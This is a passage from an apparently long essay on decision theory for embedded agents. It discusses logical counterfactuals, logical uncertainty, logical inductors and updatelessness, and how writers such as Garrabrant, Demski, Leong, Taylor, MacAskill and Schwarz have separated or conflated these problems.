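A logical inductor seems to offer a neater method, because Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to refine its probabilities over time. The agent could use the prices from a day before the market settled the fact in question. Bunthut, in *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests why running the inductor only briefly often gives sensible answers. If a supposition is fewer proof steps from its consequences than from the axioms, the market will probably link it to them before it can prove or refute the consequences directly. In the case of the two bills, getting from "I output 5" to "I receive five dollars" takes only a step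 or two, while working out the program's output might take a million.

The agent has to stop reasoning after it finds the link but before it refutes the supposition. For some programs, there may be no such point. For example, if the last line of the code is an instruction to output 10, the refutation is as short as the link.

Bunthut wants to remove the dependence on timing by blocking the refutation directly. Sentences are treated as points, with a line between two sentences whenever a single inference leads from one to the other. To suppose that a theorem is false, the agent has to break every path that leads to it from the axioms. Removing only the theorem would leave its double negation, which leads to all the same conclusions, so the agent must alter a set of sentences that every proof of the theorem passes through. There are many such sets, and Bunthut did not know how to choose one.

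Hebbar's third candidate does not require ignorance to detect a link. It measures how much the arguments for two facts have in common. In information theory, the mutual information of two strings is

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the string or strings. Hebbar replaces programs with proofs. If the shortest proofs of A and B take 1,000 and 1,200 lines, and the shortest proof of both together takes 1,300, then they share about 900 lines and the facts are linked. This would happen if A and B were about two copies of the same program, since one calculation would do for both. Because people and programs can be confident of things they have not proved, Hebbar would extend the measure from proofs to heuristic arguments.

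One reader objected that probabilities can be negatively related, while a proof of A can never make B harder to prove. The shared lines also show only that the two copies' outputs are connected, but the agent needs to know what the second copy would output if the first gave an output it does not actually give. Shared proofs of the actual outputs do not directly answer that. Hebbar asks how an agent can forget the value of a logical fact without forgetting how it relates to other facts, and this measure addresses only the relations between facts.

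Hebbar's best guess is a partly manual procedure. The theorist draws a graph by intuition, checks it against the agent's probabilities, and revises it until the two agree. For facts the agent knows too well, the theorist uses a rewound model or the shared-argument measure. Hebbar says a proper formalization would remove the intuitive first step.

### How much to erase

Chris Leong proposed a related method seven years earlier in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). In Leong's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The large box may hold $1 million, and the small one holds $1,000. Because the predictor is perfect, once an agent sees the million, only one action is consistent with what it knows. Leong has the agent erase its knowledge of its decision, and therefore also its knowledge that the large box is full. It can then compare two kinds of agent without contradiction.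 Agents who take only the large box find $1 million in it, while agents who take both boxes find the large one empty and leave with $1,000.

In the choice between the two bills, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it outputs 5 with some probability p and 10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero. If it still knew that it maximizes money, 10 would be the only possible output, and it would have no other output to compare it with.

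But erasing that knowledge can also cause problems. Suppose an agent who takes one box will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent who takes both will later choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent has forgotten that it prefers more money, it cannot tell whether taking both boxes leads to a total of $1,000 or $10,001,000. Leong avoids this problem by combining all three decisions into one policy.

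Leong admitted to having no criterion for how much an agent should forget, but argued that anyone who supplied one would have largely solved the problem of logical counterfactuals. A commenter replied that forgetting has so many free parameters that the proposal hardly reduces the problem. The commenter also pointed out that a decision theorist can work out by hand what an agent should forget, but the agent does not have this outside view of itself.

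Later in 2019, in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong became less satisfied with erasure. Leong now thought it better to weaken "I see a full box" to "I see a full box, or the predictor is simulating me seeing one" than to delete it. This raised the general question of which assumption to relax, and Leong concluded that social convention, not mathematics, makes one choice more natural than another. Convention may be enough for people to agree on what a puzzle means, but a program needs a rule it can apply.

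The rule in Hebbar's operator is to forget whatever is downstream of the action. To apply it, the agent needs a graph of what depends on what, and it may have to forget things before it can find that graph. Going back to a particular time avoids this circularity, because the agent can pick a date without knowing the graph. But it then forgets whatever it learned after that date, whether or not those are the right things to forget.

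### A fact that the agent would do better to ignore

An agent can also lose by using logical facts that do not depend on its action. Garrabrant described this problem in 2017 as the second of two obstacles and called it "no updatelessness for computations".

Each day, an agent again outputs 5 or 10 and earns that amount. There is also a hidden bit, 0 or 1, given by the truth of a logical sentence. The agent learns the bit before it acts. A predictor that is otherwise far more powerful does not, and considers both values equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large extra reward, provided that the predictor expects it to output 5 when the bit is 0. With a reward of 100, chosen for illustration, the agent's possible policies have these results:

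| Output if the bit is 0 | Output if the bit is 1 | Earned if 0 | Earned if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The second policy is the best, but Garrabrant's agent settles on the first. When it knows that the bit is 0, it can't get the reward, so it chooses 10 over 5. When it knows that the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0. Garrabrant notes that similar situations are common. Someone who sometimes has a secret may do well to refuse questions even when they have none, so that a refusal reveals nothing. Poker players have the same reason to play some weak hands like strong ones.

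Before it learns the bit, the agent would like to commit to outputting 5 if the bit is 0. It would therefore prefer to follow a decision theory other than its own, which Garrabrant considers an especially bad sign.

The remedy would be logical updatelessness, which means choosing as one would have chosen before learning certain logical facts. Garrabrant's example shows why this is a separate problem from logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals. When the bit is 0, the agent knows it is 0, and its estimates of what each output would earn, 5 and 10, are correct. The predictor also has perfectly accurate counterfactuals about what the agent would do if someone fed it a false bit. The agent still averages 47.5 less than it could, because it chooses by what it knows now. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* also lists the three problems separately, and finds it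 unclear what metaphysics would suit any of them.

Hebbar's operator does not remove this obstacle. In the problem that *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls counterlogical mugging, a predictor asks an agent for, say, $100 because a certain digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it expected the agent to hand over the $100 in the odd case. The digit is not downstream of the agent's choice, so the operator does not forget it. Hebbar accepts that an agent using the operator refuses to pay unless its designer adds logical updatelessness separately.

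### No prior to go back to

If the hidden bit were an ordinary observation, a Bayesian agent could solve Garrabrant's problem by going back to its prior, the fixed set of probabilities it started with, and choosing the policy with the best average outcome under those probabilities.

A logical inductor has only a sequence of prices, which traders change for many reasons besides the publication of a theorem. The earliest prices may be absurd, and any later prices already reflect some of what the agent has learned. Researchers tried to build a substitute prior, the universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that receives no theorems, but Garrabrant reports that it does not work for this purpose. *Doubts about Updatelessness* says that thinking about how universal inductors handle counterlogical mugging made its author less confident that full updatelessness is achievable.

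Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes the difficulty as a change of goals. While an agent is unsure of a logical fact, it has to care about worlds where the fact is false. After learning the fact, it may stop caring about those worlds, so the earlier and later agents want different things. Logical induction explains how to be uncertain about a computation, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it doesn't clarify how to update on one.

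A partial solution, proposed in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, is to let an early stage of the inductor choose the policy. The policy is a program that the agent later runs with the current market prices as input. Because the early stage knows less, its beliefs can include correlations that disappear at better-informed stages. In Garrabrant's problem, the stage would have to be late enough to know that the predictor is reliable but early enough not to know the bit. Such a stage could select "output 5 if the bit is 0, and 10 if it is 1".

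The early stage also chooses for an agent that knows much more than it does. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* compares this to a person who has to direct a more powerful AI. An agent can list in advance what to do after each ordinary observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. But later selves have to think to learn logical facts, so the early stage must hand control to a program whose reasoning it cannot understand.

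The early stage may also be wrong. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of "trapped priors". If the early stage is mistaken about how to respond to some discovery, the discovery cannot correct the mistake. The paper does grant that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do well by the standards of a given prior.

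Hebbar's agents also have to distinguish observations from logical arguments, because they update to some extent on logical arguments but not on observations. An agent can use the result of a sum it does itself, but reading the same result off a calculator counts as an observation, so the agent does not update on it. Hebbar calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly and does not know whether there is a better way.

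### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) questions whether to construct these counterfactuals at all. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A always takes X in that situation. If it still believes it could have taken Y, it seems to believe in a world where A gives an output it cannot give. Taylor doubts that any theory of such worlds could succeed, because enough reasoning about them always leads to a contradiction.

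Under what Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While deciding, the robot does not know its action, so it can work out what each action would imply and take the one with the best guaranteed result. This is close to the argument from uncertainty, but Taylor points out, as that argument's defenders seldom do, that the implications are informative only to someone who does not yet know the action. To the robot's later self, or to an observer with a faster computer, every implication from the untaken action is trivially true. Two agents with different knowledge will therefore disagree about whether a third chose well, with no neutral standard to settle the matter. Nonrealism also leaves the robot open to spurious proofs. Taylor thinks the robot would probably need the chicken rule, which leads to the trouble at Troll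 Bridge.

Demski replied that a nonrealist is better off using conditional probabilities than implications. Demski believes the agent can escape both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge if it treats conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek recommends, rather than as ratios of unconditional probabilities.

Taylor had been a nonrealist but came to prefer the other alternative, policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been some other program, B, instead of A, and the robot would have read B when it looked at its code. This avoids supposing that a program gives an output it cannot give. A spurious proof also no longer matters, because a proof that A takes X does not apply to a robot whose code is B. The drawback is that what the robot sees at a given moment can depend on what it does afterward. The supposition also changes the past, because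 if the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B.

Demski objected that such a world might be very different from ours. Suppose going left has paid 10 and going right has paid 5 many times, and the agent considers going right. The most likely world in which its code goes right after that history may be one where the history was a fluke and the right path usually pays 100. The agent would then go right because of rewards in a world it does not live in, much as the agent with the cosmic ray went left because of damage it did not have. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to suppose that a reward-maximizing program goes right when left pays more. Taylor also expected the approach to have much in common with evidential decision theory, and did not claim to have a finished theory.

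A commenter proposed keeping the other world as close to ours as possible by making B identical to A except that B returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea, but noted that a troll could punish a special case like this written into the code.

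## Where the two problems have been run together

Few writers set out the argument from uncertainty in four steps. It usually appears as a passing remark, and the reader has to work out whether the remark is about how likely an action is or what would follow from it. Only some of the remarks that seem to confuse the two problems actually do. These are easier to identify after looking at texts that keep the problems apart.

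### Two entries in a list of open problems

Demski and Garrabrant divide the study of embedded agents into four areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, an agent's trust in the successors it builds, and conflicts among its own parts. They place logical counterfactuals under decision theory, which covers how such an agent chooses, and list logical updatelessness there as a separate entry. They place logical uncertainty, where the task is to combine logic with probability, under embedded world-models, which covers how an agent can represent a world larger than itself. Placing it there makes sense because a program that made forecasts but no choices would still need probabilities for the outputs of other programs.

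Demski and Garrabrant word the entry on counterfactuals less helpfully, asking how to reason about taking action B "given that you can prove that you will instead take action A". This makes the problem sound as if it comes from knowing too much, so that an agent without the proof would avoid it. They later explain that they do not expect intelligent machines to get into trouble by deducing their own actions. The case interests them because it exposes a confusion about consequences, which arises even when an agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger pile of money.

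Functional decision theory (FDT) separates the two problems in its notation. Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory's choice as FDT(P, G, x), where x is what the agent has observed. P is a probability distribution that covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones. For example, it includes a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, and they hope P assigns most of the probability to 7336. G is a graph of which facts depend on which. A theory of logical uncertainty would supply P, and a theory of logical counterfactuals would supply G or something that serves the same purpose.

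### "There will always be some uncertainty"

The simplest way to run the two problems together is to treat the five-and-ten problem as solved because no real agent is certain of its code, its hardware or its choice. Demski and Garrabrant say that people often suggest the hardware version, but they don't name anyone. One reader of their survey similarly asked how an embedded agent could be certain of its source code, or even that it is a computer. The reader argued that an agent without that certainty has a reason to keep looking until it finds that the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars.

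Demski and Garrabrant reply to the hardware version that a spurious proof can persist even when the agent has doubts, and that a possible fault, such as a cosmic ray, makes an estimate defined but does not make it reasonable. Searching for more proofs does not clearly help either. In the strict problem, the agent can prove "if I output 10, I get 10", but as long as it outputs 5, "if I output 10, I get 0" is also a theorem. An agent that kept searching would find both and could not choose between them by logic alone.

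Demski and Garrabrant also consider agents with bounded reasoning. Unlike a textbook Bayesian reasoner, such an agent need not know its own action. But they say that rejecting logical omniscience "doesn't eliminate the issue", because the agent may still have the same problem.

One of their examples shows that being certain of an action does not by itself cause a bad choice. A person who knows they will take the ten dollars may try to imagine taking the five and think, "I'd have to be blind!" The prediction is absurd, but it makes the five look bad, so the person takes the ten. A formal agent that knows it will take the five can likewise make an absurd prediction about the ten, which keeps it from finding out that it should take the ten. Both are certain of their actions, but only the agent chooses badly. Garrabrant's market with the rich trader showed that an agent can also choose badly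 when each action has a positive probability.

### What people expected of a theory of logical uncertainty

Some more careful writers hoped that a good theory of logical uncertainty would lead to a theory of counterfactuals, without treating the two problems as the same. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein were not sure it was even meaningful to ask which laws of logic fail when a deterministic algorithm gives a different output. They thought it plausible that a better understanding of logical uncertainty, which had no satisfactory theory yet, would "shed some light on these issues", but said that a deeper understanding of logical counterfactuals seemed necessary regardless.

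Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction the following year. Besides probabilities for sentences, it gives expected values for quantities that a formula fixes but the reasoner may not have worked out. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n − 1)/n)]

Let X be the payoff of the program with the two bills, divided by ten, so the five counts as 0.5 and the ten as 1. Suppose on day 4 the program gives probability 0.4 to the output 5 and 0.6 to the output 10, and its prices respect the payment rule. The four probabilities are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, and their average is 0.8. This is the familiar forecast of eight dollars, which does not help the program choose a bill.

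The theory also lets a reasoner condition on some falsehoods forever. "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is almost certainly false. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute this sentence, so the sentence keeps a positive probability even in the limit. A logical inductor can condition on it, and the result is still a logical inductor for a consistent set of axioms. By contrast, if a program outputs 10, running it refutes the sentence "This program outputs 5", and the guarantees about conditioning become vacuous. An agent comparing its options needs to suppose falsehoods of this second kind. The theory therefore met most of the standards that earlier writers had set for beliefs about logic, but not the one about contradictory suppositions.

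Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve of those standards in their shorter 2017 paper, including calibration, self-knowledge, self-trust and a refusal to rule out anything consistent. All twelve concern what a reasoner should believe, and a reasoner could meet them without considering an action.

People who later used logical inductors to make decisions had to add something to them. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* considers two obstacles that Garrabrant described in 2017, reasoning sanely about untaken actions and being updateless about computations, and asks whether solving the first would lead to a solution to the second. It assumes a notion of logical counterfactual, in the form of a hypothetical set of axioms. If those axioms prove that another strategy would have earned a certain amount, the agent should trust that result at least as much as its own intuition.

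*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* tries to get counterfactuals from the market itself. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) An agent looks at what earlier agents did and at what traders predicted for each action those agents could have taken. The traders earn rewards for predicting what would be the case, and the agent uses their predictions to rate its present options. The designer must change both the inductor and the traders to take a possible action as an input, which an ordinary logical inductor does not do.

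### An objection from probability theory

Critics of FDT have sometimes argued that probability theory leaves no room for the suppositions FDT needs. The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) uses a special symbol for the probability that some state of the world would hold if the agent's algorithm gave a certain output. MacAskill says in a parenthesis that the symbol's meaning is unclear, and refers to an argument that no such probability function can exist, because any probability function must assign probability 1 to all logical facts and everything they entail.

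This objection could be about P or about G. It is about P if it concerns the agent's ordinary beliefs. If the code yields 10, a classical probability function gives "the code yields 5" a probability of zero, so an agent with such beliefs could not be unsure of its output. The objection is about G if it concerns the beliefs that the agent adopts for the sake of argument when it supposes that the code yields 5.

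Schwarz's review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, develops the second reading. Someone who supposes that the algorithm outputs 5 presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because otherwise 0 might equal 1 and calculation would be useless. But the axioms entail that the algorithm does not output 5. The person is then certain of the axioms but not of something they entail, which no classical probability function allows. Schwarz thinks this matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem by James Joyce that derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from more basic conditions on preferences and beliefs. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when the agent supposes something.

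Another of Schwarz's worries involves no probabilities. Suppose FDT in fact recommends B in one decision problem and B′ in another. If we suppose instead that it recommends A in the first, does it still recommend B′ in the second? If not, FDT may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation. Being certain of everything FDT actually recommends would not answer this question.

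Replying to MacAskill in comments on a draft of the critique, Demski took the parenthesis as a sign of how closely the two problems are intertwined, and then separated them. Logical induction largely answers the point about certainty, because it extends probability to reasoners who are unsure what their knowledge entails. But this does not mean that anyone can define logical counterfactuals in the way FDT requires. Logical induction had so far yielded only what Demski called a "logically uncertain evidential conditional", which is closer in spirit to evidential decision theory (EDT) and matches FDT in some problems but not in general. Demski granted that this gap would seem damning if a rival theory could avoid it.

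The reply also weakens Schwarz's argument a little. The daily prices of a logical inductor break the classical rules before the agent supposes anything, so breaking them under a supposition is not by itself disqualifying. But the reply does not restore Joyce's theorem or settle which parts of arithmetic to keep.

Demski doubted that any rival avoids the gap. Demski argued that causal decision theory (CDT) faces it too, because physics is mathematics and so physical counterfactuals are mathematical ones. A reader replied that one can describe physics as a system that changes over time and ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed. Such a change violates physical law, but the question has a well-defined answer. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. Demski's claim about EDT was only that a defender must either handle cases in which an agent can logically know its own action, or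 show that such cases cannot arise even for an agent that is a computer program. Schwarz's review suggests a way to handle them, citing philosophers who hold that an action of probability zero can still have a conditional expected utility. But even when a conditional probability is defined, it can have almost any value, as the zero-denominator cases showed.

MacAskill makes his main complaint about counterfactuals elsewhere in the critique, and it does not rely on the parenthesis. He argues that if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, either the laws of nature, which depend on mathematics, would be radically different, or everything would be true. Either way, he imagines a world without atoms or anything of value, which is not what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Until they say what else changes along with an algorithm's output, he concludes, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory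 note".

Demski answered that CDT also takes its graph of causes as given, so its promise is of the same kind. Demski was not sure that an agent could learn physical causes more easily than logical ones. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on separate computers. If a reasoner with logical uncertainty used ordinary methods of finding causes, those methods would tend to produce logical dependencies as well. Demski warned that an agent would then arrive at its counterfactuals by accident, without a principle behind them. This argument links the two problems without confusing them. Hebbar's later attempt to infer logical causes from probabilities follows a similar idea.

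### One distribution for two jobs

Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the two problems especially easy to confuse, because in Dai's version the agent uses a single probability distribution both to assign a probability to each output of its code and to work out what would follow from that output.

riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, sorts theories partly by the type of counterfactual they use, which may be causal, conditional or logical. EDT is "conditional" in this scheme, while UDT and FDT are both "logical". But in the discussion of the post, Dai described the original UDT as conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution, which sounds like the conditional type. The label "logical" covers both what the agent supposes, a statement about its code, and how it supposes it.

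Demski thought the three types captured the way people usually talk, but preferred to think of two separate distinctions, causal or evidential and logical or not. On that scheme, the theories fall into place as follows:

| | The agent conditions on the statement | The agent intervenes and holds some facts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is about its physical action | EDT | CDT |
| The statement is about the output of its code | Dai's UDT | FDT |

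Logical uncertainty matters for both theories in the bottom row, because they require beliefs about mathematical facts. The columns differ in what "if" means, and this difference also applies in the top row, where the statement is an ordinary physical one.

In the same discussion, Chris Leong asked why UDT needs logical uncertainty, since Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker do not seem to require it. Dai answered that UDT needs it just to define what conditioning on an action means, since the agent conditions on a statement about what its code outputs. Leong still could not see why an agent would typically need uncertainty to work out the consequences of that statement.

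Rob Bensinger, another participant, then gave a different kind of answer. He said that every choice an agent could consider, except the one its code will make, is logically inconsistent, so an agent that wants to judge the others needs a way to reason about inconsistent situations without concluding that everything is true in them. Leong asked whether one could use consistent situations instead, and whether people meant talk of logical counterfactuals literally or as an analogy.

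Dai had explained what makes the conditional estimate defined, and Bensinger had explained why the agent needs a counterfactual. In Dai's theory, conditioning on an uncertain distribution is supposed to make the estimate defined and also supply the counterfactual, so neither of them had to say which they were addressing. Leong's puzzlement was reasonable, because a textbook statement of Newcomb's problem already lists what follows from each choice, and the agent only has to compare the results. Demski made the related point that a standard game-theoretic version of UDT can handle many such problems, but assumes we already know which part of the world is the agent. An agent that has to find its own place in the world from its source code isn't given a list of what follows from each choice.

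swordsintoploughshares (2018), in *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory*, comes closer to a real conflation. The post calls an agent autonomous with respect to itself if it cannot predict its own actions, and suggests that a lack of this autonomy is the source of the five-and-ten problem. An agent with a logical inductor may believe that it always takes the five-dollar bill, or that it always takes the ten, and be right either way. According to the post, FDT works because it considers each self-consistent possibility separately and chooses the best. An FDT agent does not know her decision until she has made it, and this uncertainty protects her.

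Uncertainty keeps both possibilities open, but to choose the better one, the agent has to know what each would bring. An FDT agent relies on her graph for this. Without the graph, she would be just as uncertain but would have only her conditional estimates, which may be as wrong as those of Garrabrant's agent. The post discusses the chicken rule, which also keeps an agent uncertain but creates new problems. It asks whether the rule produces "the wrong kind of uncertainty", a blind randomness unlike the thoughtful uncertainty of an FDT agent. It does not consider that the agent might be missing something other than uncertainty. Leong commented that an agent might find a way to throw away harmful self-knowledge, and developed this idea into the erasure proposal the following year.

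### When the charge is fair

People who argue that conditioning is enough may be wrong, but they have not confused the two problems. Dai has reasons for preferring conditioning, and Demski spent two years looking for a proof. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* holds that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are distinct but should be equal. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* constructs counterfactuals from the agent's ignorance, but in some cases the agent only imagines being ignorant.

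The charge is fair when a writer goes from "the agent is uncertain of its action" to "the agent needs no counterfactuals" without giving a reason for choosing by the conditional estimate. By this standard, it applies to few of the named texts. Soares and Fallenstein expressed a hedged hope. Schwarz lists the worries about impossible suppositions one by one. MacAskill passes on someone else's argument in a single sentence, which is ambiguous because it is so short. The suggestion about imperfect hardware is the clearest case, but Demski and Garrabrant do not say who made it, and whoever made it may have had more to say. The 2018 post makes much the same move, though it is presented as mere intuition.

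When it is unclear which problem a passage is about, it helps to ask whether the difficulty would disappear if someone ran the program and told the agent the result. It would for a late digit of pi, so that difficulty is logical uncertainty. It would remain in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, where an agent who sees the million already knows that it takes one box. A comment on Leong's proposal, *clarifying logical counterfactuals*, points out that people still discuss theories such as CDT, which would take both boxes, so it is not meaningless to ask what would happen if the agent did.

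One can also ask whether the passage needs a probability for the action or a value for it. The chicken rule needs a probability, since it applies when an action becomes too unlikely. The comparison that follows needs a value for each action, and the probabilities may cancel out. In Demski and Garrabrant's entry on counterfactuals, an agent can prove it will take A. It would have to put a value on B before choosing even without that proof, although the proof makes the problem sound like one about knowledge.
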